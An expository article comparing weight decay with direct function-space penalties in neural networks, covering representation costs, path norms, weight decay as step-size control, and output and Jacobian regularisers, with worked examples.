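# Regularising a neural network's function or its weights, and whether SGD already smooths the function

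## Weights, functions and what smooth means

Regularisation means constraining a statistical model so that it doesn't fit its training data too closely and does better on new data. In neural networks, people usually do this by keeping the network's internal numbers, its weights, small. They can instead constrain the function the network computes directly, for instance by penalising steep slopes or sudden bends. The two approaches are equivalent in some networks and very different in others. Networks often do well on new data without either, and many researchers suspect that the usual training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, already tends towards smooth functions.

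### What a network computes

A neural network is a function built from small parts called neurons. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as a fixed function, the activation, applied to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a number called the bias. The most important activation here is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With a single input x, weight w and bias b, a ReLU neuron computes max(0, wx + b). If w is positive, its graph is flat up to x = −b/w and then rises in a straight line.

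A network with one hidden layer adds up many such ramps, each multiplied by an outgoing weight:

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_h·max(0, w_h·x + b_h) + c

The input x may be a single number or a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, in which case each wᵢ is a list of the same length. For a single-number input, the graph of f consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer of neurons into the next. The architecture fixes the number of neurons and their connections, but not the weights and biases. Each choice of weights and biases is a point in *weight space*, and the functions that the architecture can produce make up its *function space*.

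### How training works

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit a set of examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). A loss measures the misfit, for instance the average squared error

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where θ stands for all the weights and biases together. Gradient descent (GD) works out how L would change if each weight moved a little, and then moves all of them in the direction that lowers L fastest: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). The number η is the *step size*, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a small random batch of examples at each step, which is cheaper and makes every step a noisy version of the GD step.

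Averaging the gradient over a batch of B independent examples divides the variance of its noise by B, so a larger batch allows a larger step. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) gives the exact relation for a single linear neuron. The largest step at which training stays stable grows in proportion to B while the batch is small compared with the number of directions in which the inputs vary appreciably. For larger batches, it levels off at the limit for full-batch GD, which depends on how strongly the loss curves in weight space (its sharpness).

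### Overfitting, and solutions that fit equally well

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) illustrates overfitting with points that lie on a cubic curve plus a little noise. A degree-8 polynomial fits these points more closely than a cubic does, but it also fits the noise, so it predicts new points badly. The classical remedy is to minimise L(θ) + λR(θ) instead of the training loss L(θ) alone, where R measures complexity and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The most common version, *weight decay*, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Under plain SGD, this is equivalent to taking R to be a multiple of the sum of squared weights.

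Standard neural networks can do well on new data without explicit regularisation, although classical theory suggests that large networks badly need it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image data set with random ones and found that standard networks fitted them almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks did well on new images, and only slightly worse without weight decay and the other usual regularisers. The networks could therefore easily memorise noise, and something other than these regularisers made them generalise well on real data.

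A network that fits every training example exactly, or almost exactly, is an *interpolating solution*, and there are usually many. Suppose the training data are two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The straight line f(x) = x passes through both. So does g(x) = max(0, 2x − 1), which stays at zero until x = ½ and then rises twice as steeply as f. Both functions have zero loss, so if training returns one and hardly ever the other, something other than the loss must explain it. *Implicit bias* is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

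In linear models, the bias can be computed exactly. Take a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with a single training example, input (1, 2) and target 2. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit it. Gradient descent from zero can only move along the direction (1, 2), because every gradient is a multiple of the input, so it converges to (0.4, 0.8), the fitting pair with the smallest sum of squares. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves the general statement. It also shows that adding a sum-of-squares penalty with coefficient λ to the loss and letting λ shrink to zero leads to the same solution, so gradient descent from zero already has the effect of a vanishing weight penalty.

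The word "vanishing" is essential because a penalty with a fixed positive λ gives up some fit for a lower R, which is desirable when the labels are noisy. Once training has driven the loss to zero, implicit bias only selects among functions that fit the training data equally well. Sterkenburg and colleagues, following Belkin, reserve "regularisation" for the trade-off and "inductive bias" for the selection.

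Zhao then writes w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and runs gradient descent on u₁ and u₂ from tiny equal starting values. The loss is the same as before for any given w₁ and w₂. But a weight near zero now moves slowly, and the weight attached to the larger input grows faster. Training ends close to (0, 1), the pair of non-negative weights that fits the data with the smallest sum. Changing how the parameters encode the function has changed which function training finds.

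### Many weights, one function

In ReLU networks, many different weight settings give the same function. Consider one neuron with an outgoing weight, f(x) = a·max(0, wx + b), and the usual penalty on its two weights, ½(a² + w²). With a = 1, w = 1 and b = −1, the function is max(0, x − 1) and the penalty is 1. With a = 0.1, w = 10 and b = −10, the function is still max(0, x − 1), but the penalty is 50.005. Dividing a by any positive number and multiplying w and b by the same number never changes the function, and an extreme enough number makes the penalty arbitrarily large. A penalty on the function's outputs or slopes would be the same for all these settings, because the function is the same, with slope aw = 1 to the right of x = 1.

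The choice among these settings matters even when nobody penalises the weights. For a training example at x = 2, the derivatives of the network's output with respect to a, w and b are 1, 2 and 1 in the first setting, and 10, 0.2 and 0.1 in the second. A small gradient step moves the output in proportion to the sum of their squares, which is 6 in the first setting and 100.05 in the second. With the same error and step size, the output therefore moves nearly seventeen times as far in the second. This is one way a training procedure that acts only on weights could come to favour some functions over others.

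Rescaling is one of several sources of redundancy. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, also leaves the function alone. For networks with one hidden layer, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, shows that beyond such immediate redundancies only one more kind exists, which comes from the identity max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. It can connect networks that look unrelated. His example has two inputs: the functions

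max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + max(0, −x₁ − 1) + max(0, −x₂ − 1) − 6

max(0, −x₁ − x₂ + 2) + max(0, x₁ + 1) + max(0, x₂ + 1) − 10

agree everywhere, although every neuron in one faces the opposite way from its counterpart in the other.

In deeper networks every hidden neuron has its own free scaling factor λ. Multiplying the weight from neuron u to neuron v by λᵥ/λᵤ and the bias of v by λᵥ leaves the output unchanged (*Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, 2024). Networks often have redundancy beyond swapping and rescaling neurons. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) estimated that the proportion of randomly initialised networks without this extra redundancy falls towards zero with depth and rises towards one with width. There is not yet a full description of the redundancy in deep networks, though Gegenfurtner and Grillo (2026), in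 *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, supplied one for typical weight settings in a family of three-layer networks with a bottleneck.

In modern architectures too, different weights can give the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, point out that in the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the "query" weights can be multiplied by any invertible matrix without changing the function, as long as the "key" weights are changed to cancel it. Batch normalisation, a common step that standardises a layer's signals, makes the output independent of the scale of the incoming weights, so those weights and the penalty on them could shrink almost to zero while the function stayed the same.

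Distance in weights can be a poor stand-in for distance in function during training. *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2019) shows this with an image classifier, small by later standards, trained from three random starting points on 5,000 images. The paper measures the distance between two networks in function space by the difference between their outputs on the same images. In weight space, the runs started far apart and moved further apart. In function space, they started at nearly the same place, followed nearly the same path early on, and separated only late in training. For most of training, larger changes in the weights from one pass through the data to the next even went with smaller changes in the function.

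### What "smooth" means

Mathematicians often call a function smooth if it has derivatives of every order. In the present debate the word refers to a quantity, and there are two families of it. *First-order smoothness* concerns how steep the function is. The standard measure is the average size of the gradient with respect to the input,

S₁(f) = E‖∇ₓf(x)‖

where E is the average over inputs x. *Second-order smoothness* concerns how much the function bends, and for a single input the standard measure is

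S₂(f) = ∫ |f″(x)| dx

A ReLU network has no second derivative at its kinks, so the jump in slope replaces it there. A low value of either means a smooth function.

S₁ and S₂ can disagree about which function is smoother. In *Does SGD Implicitly Optimize for Smoothness?* (2020), Volhejn and Lampert use f(x) = x and g(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) to show a weakness of first-order measures. On [0, 1], the slope of f is 1 throughout, while the slope of g is 0 on the first half and 2 on the second, so S₁ is 1 for both. But S₂(f) = 0 and S₂(g) = 2, because g has a kink where its slope jumps by 2. Any function that rises from 0 to 1 on this interval without ever turning down has an average slope of exactly 1, so S₁ is the same for all of them. The average *squared* slope would favour the straight line, since it is 1 for f and 2 for g. Conversely, S₁ is ten times as large for the line 10x as for f, but S₂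 is 0 for both because neither bends.

With many inputs, the second derivative becomes a large matrix at every point, which takes too much computation to evaluate repeatedly during training. Volhejn and Lampert instead draw a straight segment between two random data points, add up how much the gradient changes along it, and average over many such pairs. For a network with one hidden layer, one can also use the sum over neurons of |aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖. With a single input and no two kinks in the same place, this sum equals S₂ over the whole line. Although the sum is computed from the weights, rescaling them as above doesn't change it, and it is 1 for both settings of that neuron.

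Any such figure depends on the set of inputs used. The function g is constant on [0, ½], so it is perfectly smooth there by either measure. Its average slope on [0, 2] is 1.5, so it no longer ties with f. Similarly, the neuron max(0, x − 1) has no effect if every input lies below 1. In practice, researchers average over the data, or over lines between data points, because they can't average over every possible image. A network may therefore count as smooth near its data even if its output changes sharply a short distance away.

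Smooth does not mean correct either. If the true relation behind the two training points is g, a procedure that always returns f will be wrong at every x strictly between them. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this objection to explanations of deep learning's success that appeal to a bias towards smooth or simple functions. Classical theory has theorems that link the limited capacity of a whole class of functions to good prediction, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the smoothness of a single function. The claim that smoother is better therefore remains an assumption about the data.

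### Two questions and the evidence for them

Researchers have used four kinds of evidence to study how penalising a network's function differs from penalising its weights, and whether SGD makes a function penalty redundant by finding smooth functions on its own. These kinds of evidence are not interchangeable.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) proves that gradient descent on very wide networks with one hidden layer learns a function close to a spline, a smooth curve through the data points. The spline's form depends on how the weights are initialised. The result does not directly apply to deep networks of ordinary width.

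In a head-to-head comparison, researchers train the same network with weight decay and with a penalty on the function, then compare the errors on new data. This can show which method works better on a given task, provided that they tuned both with equal care, but it cannot easily show why. It can also test whether SGD already makes the function penalty redundant. If the penalty improves on plain SGD, then SGD alone was not providing the penalty's full benefit.

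A measurement of a trained network's smoothness is hard to interpret without a comparison, and the smoothest network that fits the data is usually unknown. Volhejn and Lampert therefore search for a network that fits equally well and is much smoother than the one SGD found. If they find one, SGD was not minimising that measure of smoothness. If they don't, SGD may have been minimising it, or the search may have been too weak. Even a clear result of this kind does not show whether the smoothness came from SGD or from the architecture, the starting weights or the data.

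To separate those causes, experimenters have to replace SGD. They can train with full-batch gradient descent, which removes the noise, or they can drop gradients and draw random weights until some setting fits the data. If the replacement produces functions that are just as smooth and predict just as well, SGD was not necessary for the result, which is instead explained by the architecture and the functions that random weights tend to produce (the prior over functions, in Bayesian terms). The chance that random weights fit the data falls sharply as the data set grows, so drawing them is practical only for small data sets, and a finding about a handful of examples may not carry over to millions.

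## What theory says weight decay does to the learned function

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and their weight penalties can differ. A function's *representation cost* is the lowest weight penalty with which a network of a given architecture can compute it. Because the training loss depends only on the function, minimising the loss plus λ times the weight penalty gives the same functions as minimising the loss plus λ times the representation cost. Weight decay therefore acts as a penalty on functions. Mathematicians have fully worked out what the representation cost measures for networks with one hidden layer.

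### The cheapest weights for a function

Take a network with one hidden layer and the usual penalty on its weights, which leaves out the biases:

C(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (aᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖²)

For any single neuron, (|a| − ‖w‖)² can't be negative, so

½(a² + ‖w‖²) ≥ |a|·‖w‖

with equality exactly when |a| = ‖w‖. The rescaling from the previous section can always bring about equality: dividing a by c = √(|a|/‖w‖), and multiplying w and b by it, makes the two weights the same size. For the neuron with a = 0.1 and w = 10, c is 0.1, which cuts the penalty from 50.005 to 1.

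Doing this for every neuron reduces the penalty to Σᵢ |aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖, the network's *path norm*. The representation cost of a function is therefore the smallest path norm of any network that computes it. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) gives this argument in full, following earlier work by Neyshabur and colleagues. The argument also applies to the end point of training with weight decay. At a minimum of the penalised loss, every neuron must have |a| = ‖w‖, because otherwise rescaling it would lower the penalty without changing the function.

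The path norm adds up sizes, whereas the original penalty adds up squares, and this matters in wide networks. If we replace one neuron that contributes 1 to the path norm with ten identical copies, each with a tenth of the slope, the path norm doesn't change. If we had fixed the incoming weights and penalised only the squares of the outgoing ones, splitting would have cut the sum of squares from 1 to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and a wide network could have computed the function with almost no penalty. With weight decay on both layers, extra neurons don't lower a function's penalty once the network is wide enough. For N training examples, some solution with the smallest penalty needs at most N + 1 neurons, so results about networks of unlimited width also hold for finite networks with roughly as many neurons as examples.

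### One input: the total amount of bending

With a single input, each neuron's kink changes the slope by a·|w|, which is why the path norm equals S₂, the integral of |f″(x)|, when no two kinks coincide. Savarese and colleagues prove the exact formula for the representation cost:

R(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

Here f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes far to the left and far to the right. They enter the formula because a ReLU network has no linear neurons. To represent f(x) = x, it has to compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which has a penalty of 2 even though the function never bends. The formula gives the same value because the two end slopes add up to 2. The line 10x has a penalty of 20 for the same reason.

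The formula also depends on leaving the biases unpenalised. A neuron with its kink at x = t has bias −wt. If weight decay also added ½b², the same inequality would give a penalty of |a|·|w|·√(1 + t²), so the penalty for a unit bend would be 1 at t = 0 and about 100 at t = 100. Weight decay on the biases therefore penalises a bend more the further it lies from the origin, whereas without it the penalty depends only on the size of the bend.

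The function max(0, x − 1) passes through the three training points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Its slope changes once, by 1, so its penalty is λ, the lowest possible for a function that fits these points. A second piecewise-linear function also fits them but rises to 1 at x = 0.5. Its slope is 2 up to x = 0.5, −2 from there to x = 1, and 1 afterwards. The slope changes by 4 and then by 3, so the penalty is 7λ. (The end slopes add up to only 3, so they don't affect the result.) Both functions have zero loss on the data, so only weight decay favours the first, whose penalised loss is lower by 6λ.

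For these three points, only one function has the smallest penalty, but often more than one does. Joining the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) with straight lines gives a function with a bend of 1 at x = 1 and another at x = 2, so its penalty is 2. The function max(0, 2x − 3) fits the same points with a single bend of 2 at x = 1.5, and its penalty is also 2. A curve that equals (x − 1)² between 1 and 2 and continues in straight lines on either side has the same penalty too. At x = 1.5 the three functions equal 0.5, 0 and 0.25. The penalty measures the total change of slope, so as long as the slope only increases, it doesn't matter whether the change is spread out or concentrated. Penalising ∫ f″(x)² dx instead, as classical cubic splines do, would give any function with a sharp kink an infinite penalty and select a smooth curve.

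Savarese and colleagues show that joining the data points with straight lines, and choosing suitable slopes at the two ends, always gives a function of lowest cost. They also trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons on ten points, with a small penalty of λ = 10⁻⁵. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but computed different functions. Networks with two, three and four hidden layers, trained on the same points, also learned functions with the lowest one-hidden-layer cost, though this is a single example with one input.

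This formula gives a value of 2 to both functions that the previous section used to compare measures of smoothness, f(x) = x and g(x) = max(0, 2x − 1), whereas S₂ clearly favours f. Of the functions that fit their two shared points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), max(0, x) has the lowest value, 1. It follows the straight line between the points and is flat to the left of them. So weight decay favours the straight path between data points here, but it also penalises the slope of a line that continues forever.

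### Several inputs

With two inputs, a neuron bends along a line in the input plane, and with d inputs along a hyperplane. The penalty on a network is still Σ|aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖, but it is harder to work out from the function. The obvious replacement for |f″|, the total size of the matrix of second derivatives, does not always give the right penalty, even when scaled to account for a neuron's crease running on forever. Savarese and colleagues found a counterexample, a bump built from infinitely many neurons. Its curvature fades away from the centre, so the scaled total is zero, but its penalty is positive.

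Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, found the right expression. They use the Radon transform, which replaces a function by its integrals over all hyperplanes and which also underlies the reconstruction of images in CT scanners. Each hyperplane has a direction w and a distance b from the origin, and the cost is, up to a constant,

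R(f) ≈ ∫ |∂ᵇ Rf(w, b)| dw db, with ∂ᵇ the derivative of order d + 1 in b

where Rf is the Radon transform of f. In one dimension a "hyperplane" is a single point, so the transform returns f itself, the derivative is of order 2, and the formula becomes ∫|f″| again. As written, it holds for odd d and sufficiently smooth functions. Ongie and colleagues define a more general version for the rest, including ReLU networks themselves. They also add a linear term to the network and leave its weights unpenalised, which removes the charge for straight lines. In such a network f(x) = x costs 0 and g costs 2, so here the representation cost ranks them as S₂ does.

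Parhi and Nowak developed the same idea under the name "second-order Radon total variation". *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) derives both results from one general theory. It also proves that, for N data points in general position, some optimal function needs at most N neurons plus the linear term.

The cost behaves differently from an everyday notion of smoothness. A narrow bump is expensive, as one would expect: with a fixed height and radius ε, its cost grows like 1/ε. (In one dimension, a triangular bump of height 1 that reaches ε to either side costs 4/ε.) A single crease across the whole input space is cheap however many inputs there are. But a crease that stops somewhere can be infinitely expensive. An example is the pyramid

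p(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|)

which is nowhere steeper than √2 and is zero outside a small square. Ongie and colleagues prove that no network with one hidden layer can compute it with a bounded weight penalty, even with infinitely many neurons. One can approximate it more and more closely, but the path norm then grows without limit. With a second hidden layer, the function needs only five neurons. Four of them compute |x₁| and |x₂|, and the fifth applies the outer maximum. Under the penalty for deep networks below, this costs about 2.5.

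The pyramid shows that the architecture determines which functions weight decay favours. It also shows that weight decay differs from kernel methods, in which a model is linear in a fixed set of features and the penalty is a sum of squares. Ongie and colleagues prove that no kernel method has the same penalty on functions as a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with weight decay.

### Deeper networks

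Ongie and Parhi study fully connected ReLU networks with L layers of weights, so that L = 2 means one hidden layer. Their penalty is the average of the layers' sums of squares:

C(θ) = (1/L) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

where Wₗ is the weight matrix of layer l and biases are again free. To double the network's output, one can multiply every weight matrix by 2^(1/L) and adjust the biases. The penalty then goes up by a factor of 2^(2/L), which is 2 for L = 2, about 1.41 for L = 4 and 1.15 for L = 10. In a deep network, therefore, making an existing function larger adds little to the cost.

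Using extra directions adds more to the representation cost, as networks without activation functions illustrate. Such a network with L layers computes a matrix, and its representation cost is the sum of σᵢ^(2/L), where the singular values σᵢ are the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along perpendicular directions. Let A be the matrix that keeps the first of two inputs and sets the second to zero, and let B do the reverse. Both have cost 1 at any depth. Their average halves both inputs and has cost 2·(½)^(2/L). This is 1 for L = 2, the same as for A and B, but 1.41 for L = 4 and 1.74 for L = 10. As L grows, it approaches 2, the number of directions in use (the rank of the matrix).

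So for L > 2, the average of two functions can have a higher cost than either of them. This means the unit ball, the set of all functions with cost at most 1, is not convex, because the straight line between two of its members can leave the set. Ongie and Parhi prove that the unit ball is also not convex for ReLU networks with more than two layers of weights, if they have at least two inputs and at least two outputs. Their proof averages two functions in the unit ball that each vary in only one direction, and shows that the average must have a cost greater than 1.

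For one hidden layer, with the linear term left free, the cost has the basic properties of a norm, a general measure of size. If the loss is convex, as squared error is, the penalised problem over functions is therefore convex too. Any mixture of two optimal functions is then also optimal, as with the different functions through the four points above. Deeper networks lack this guarantee, and two functions can both be optimal when their average is not. The standard smoothness measures S₁ and S₂ have convex unit balls, so where the theorem applies, no penalty on average slope or total bending, however scaled, can equal weight decay on a deep network. The deep-network cost could still be within constant factors of some norm, a question Ongie and Parhi leave open. Their theorem also doesn't cover deep networks with a single output.

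One link to smoothness survives at every depth. A ReLU never increases the difference between two signals, so a network can be no steeper than the product of its layers' weight norms. From this Ongie and Parhi obtain

steepest slope of f ≤ R(f)^(L/2)

A function with cost 3 has a slope of at most 3 when L = 2, but the bound allows a slope of 243 when L = 10, so the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Gentle slopes also don't guarantee a low cost, since the pyramid has gentle slopes and infinite cost at L = 2.

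Take the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can represent a fixed function, and divide it by the network's depth. As depth goes to infinity, this quantity is at least the largest rank of the function's matrix of first derivatives, which is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move near any one input. Jacot has conjectured that for piecewise-linear functions it converges to the "bottleneck rank", the smallest number of intermediate variables through which one can compute the function. If he is right, very deep networks with weight decay would favour functions that can be computed through few intermediate variables, and how much the functions bend would hardly matter. There is an explicit formula for the smallest sum of squared weights in networks with a single hidden layer, but no one has one for practical depths.

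### Where the translation breaks down

All these results concern the smallest weight penalty among all weights that give the same function. An actual network's penalty is only an upper bound on that minimum and can be far above it, as in the neuron with penalty 50.005. Rannen Triki, Berman and Blaschko (2017), in *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks*, note that the norm of the weights is therefore not a norm of the function.

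They also show that one can't fix this by computing a proper function norm exactly. From a logical formula, they construct a ReLU network of depth 4 whose output is zero everywhere unless some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A norm is zero only for the zero function, so anyone who could compute the norm from the weights could also decide whether the formula has a solution. That problem is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. The argument depends only on when a norm is zero, so it also applies to the size measure that Ongie and Parhi build from their representation cost, which is likewise zero only for the zero function. In practice one can lower a weight penalty, which is easy to compute, but one can't check how close it is to the true cost of a deep network's function.

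The equivalence between penalising the weights and penalising the function holds at the global minimum of the penalised loss. Ongie and Parhi deliberately leave aside how an algorithm would reach that minimum. Because the loss is not convex in the weights, SGD may stop at weights whose function is far from the lowest-penalty function that fits the data.

The derivation also depends on the activation function. It moved a factor from one layer to the other without changing the network's function, which works for ReLU because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for any positive c. Tanh, sigmoid and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models) lack this property. For example, tanh(2z) is not 2·tanh(z). Lu and Zhang (2026), in *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, warn that for such activations a plain parameter norm may not define a sensible measure of functions. They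 replace it with a weighted norm, and the faster its weighting grows with the size of a neuron's weights, the smoother the functions it allows. This gives a good theory of a different penalty, but it doesn't explain ordinary weight decay in a GELU network.

### Normalisation: the penalty becomes a step-size control

In networks with batch normalisation, the penalty on the weights doesn't translate into any penalty on the function, because the output doesn't depend on the length of the incoming weight vectors. These weights add nothing to any function's representation cost, so penalising them doesn't favour one function over another. Weight decay still affects how these networks train.

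Suppose that the loss depends only on the direction of a weight vector w, and let r be the length of w. When w is longer, a step of a given size turns it less, and the gradient is also proportionally smaller. If the gradient has length g at r = 1, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves w by ηg/r and so turns it by an angle of about ηg/r². The *effective step size* is therefore η/r², and halving r makes each step turn w about four times as far. Van Laarhoven pointed out in 2017 that weight decay acts on networks with this property mainly through the effective step size.

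The loss doesn't change along w, so each gradient step is perpendicular to w and makes it longer, increasing its squared length r² by η²g²/r². Weight decay with strength λ reduces r² by about 2ηλr² per step. The length settles where the two effects balance, at r⁴ = ηg²/(2λ), and each step then turns the vector by an angle of √(2ηλ). With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree. Weight decay therefore sets how fast the weights rotate, and this speed depends only on the product ηλ.

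D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, argue that something similar happens in modern networks generally, including those that are not exactly insensitive to the scale of their weights. They trained ResNet18 on the image data sets CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with small and large step sizes and with and without weight decay. Halfway through, they lowered the step size to 0.001 in every run. Runs with the same λ then reached the same training loss and weight norm, and so the same penalised loss. But their test errors differed, and the best results came only from runs that had started with large steps, so the value of the penalised loss can't explain how well these networks generalised. This is consistent with the theorems on representation cost, which concern the lowest minimum and not test error, but it shows that they explain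 little here.

D'Angelo and colleagues also trained on Tiny-ImageNet for 200 epochs with many combinations of η and λ. Those with the same product ηλ gave similar test errors, and the best product was about 0.005. The same product appears in the calculation above, but their explanation is different. With the usual classification loss, a network that already classifies every example correctly can keep lowering its loss by growing its weights. Weight decay prevents this growth, so the loss stays above zero and random differences between batches keep moving the weights. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that this noise acts as a penalty on the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Those derivatives did shrink steadily as ηλ increased, but they are not the slopes with respect to the input that S₁ measures, so the experiment doesn't directly show that the function became smoother.

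For language models, D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters for 50,000 steps on web text, with λ equal to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model saw almost all of its data only once, so there was hardly any overfitting to prevent, and training and test loss were nearly equal even without weight decay. The runs with weight decay still ended with a lower training loss. They then trained without weight decay but adjusted the step size throughout so that η/‖w‖ matched that of a run with it. (They divided by ‖w‖ rather than its square because Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, largely removes the size of the gradient from its steps.) The loss curves matched from beginning to end, but only in 32-bit arithmetic. In the 16-bit format that practitioners use to save time and memory, the runs without weight decay diverged partway through.

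D'Angelo and colleagues say in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in their conclusion they say "seldom". "Seldom" fits their evidence better, since they proved no theorem and tested no truly large models.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) confirmed and sharpened the result for language models in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters with three optimisers on three text data sets. In each comparison, they varied the step size and weight norm in very different ways between runs, but kept the ratio of step size to weight norm the same at every step. Across 26 comparisons, the median difference between loss curves was 0.0025, and none reached 0.005. In the configuration they studied most, changing only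 the random starting weights moved the loss by 0.011, and changing only the order of the data moved it by 0.016. When they repeated D'Angelo and colleagues' test, a run without weight decay, with its step size adjusted to match a run with λ = 0.1, differed from that run's loss by 0.0048 on average.

Liu and colleagues also found that the usual explanation is incomplete. Transformers are not exactly insensitive to the scale of their weights, so the argument from batch normalisation doesn't strictly apply to them. Making them less sensitive to scale can also worsen the match. When Liu and colleagues did this by fixing the adjustable scaling factors in the remaining normalisation layers of a version without query and key normalisation, the average difference rose from 0.0052 to 0.0184. The match also got worse when the step size and weight norm oscillated quickly. The rule is accurate for gradual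 changes and well-chosen normalisation layers, but Liu and colleagues don't know why it holds.

Some researchers now design weight decay on this basis. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) treats weight decay mainly as a way to control training dynamics, and proposes multiplying its strength by the ratio of the current step size to the peak step size. The pull towards zero then weakens as the step size falls at the end of training. This moves further away from the theory of representation costs, in which λ is a fixed coefficient on the cost of representing a function.

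But the evidence that weight decay only controls the step size comes from training loss, and two networks with the same loss can compute different functions. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, studied language models that were trained further on a new task. Larger weight decay during the original training led to greater gains from the further training, in some cases even when the model had been worse beforehand. They also found that weight decay reduced overfitting to the training data, which counts against the claim that it is never useful as a regulariser. The matched runs of Liu and colleagues don't settle whether a suitable step-size schedule could produce these benefits too, because they compare loss curves, not how well the models adapt.

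## Penalising the function directly, and how it compares with weight decay

Weight decay acts on the function only indirectly, whereas a function-space penalty depends only on the network's outputs or their derivatives. Researchers have penalised the size of the outputs, their slope with respect to the input, and how much the function changes at each training step.

Penalising a function's slope differs from penalising its output even for a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The slope is the vector w, so penalising the squared slope is exactly weight decay. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) points out this equivalence. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero, the average squared output is w₁²·E[x₁²] + w₂²·E[x₂²]. When x₁ has variance 100 and x₂ has variance 1, the weights (1, 1) give a penalty of 2 under weight decay and 101 under a penalty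 on the outputs.

### The size of the outputs

Rannen Triki and colleagues add to the training loss a multiple of

(1/m) Σⱼ ‖f(zⱼ)‖²

where z₁, …, zₘ are inputs drawn from a distribution Q. At each step, the algorithm computes the loss on a training batch, draws a fresh batch of z's, runs the network on them, and adds λ times their average squared output before computing the gradient. The z's need no labels. In a classifier, the outputs are scores for the classes, and pulling them towards zero limits the network's confidence.

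This penalty measures how large the function's outputs are, not how smooth the function is. The constant function f(x) = 5 is perfectly smooth but has a penalty of 25, whereas 0.01·sin(1000x) has a penalty of about 0.00005 although its slope reaches 10. Rannen Triki and colleagues instead justify the penalty with a bound on the test error. The bound gets worse as the squared outputs grow or vary more, and as Q departs from the distribution of real inputs.

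They tried three sources of z's. Unlabelled real data match the true inputs best but are limited in number. A Gaussian distribution gives unlimited samples, but they don't look like images. A variational autoencoder, a network trained to generate new examples like its training data, gives image-like samples but tends to produce too narrow a range, so they widened its sampling distribution. With badly placed Gaussians (mean 5 and variance 2, or mean 10 and variance 1), training diverged and the network did no better than chance.

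Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2025), in *PENEX*, build an output penalty into the loss itself. For an example with correct class y, their loss is

exp(−α·f_y(x)) + ρ Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

where fⱼ is the score for class j. Without the second term, training could lower the loss forever by sending all the scores to infinity. They estimate the best ρ from each batch, which removes one setting to tune. (Bayesian priors over functions also lead to penalties on outputs.)

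### The slope, and noise as a slope penalty

The standard slope penalty is the average squared size of the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input number:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖²

Here ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J. Part of the motivation for penalising it is that Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, found that smaller Jacobians consistently went with better generalisation. This correlation doesn't show that shrinking the Jacobian improves generalisation.

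An older version, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991 as "double backpropagation", instead penalises the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. For the squared loss, this derivative is 2(f(x) − y)·∇ₓf(x), which is zero at every example the network fits exactly, however steep the function is there. This penalty therefore weakens as the fit improves, whereas a penalty on J keeps acting.

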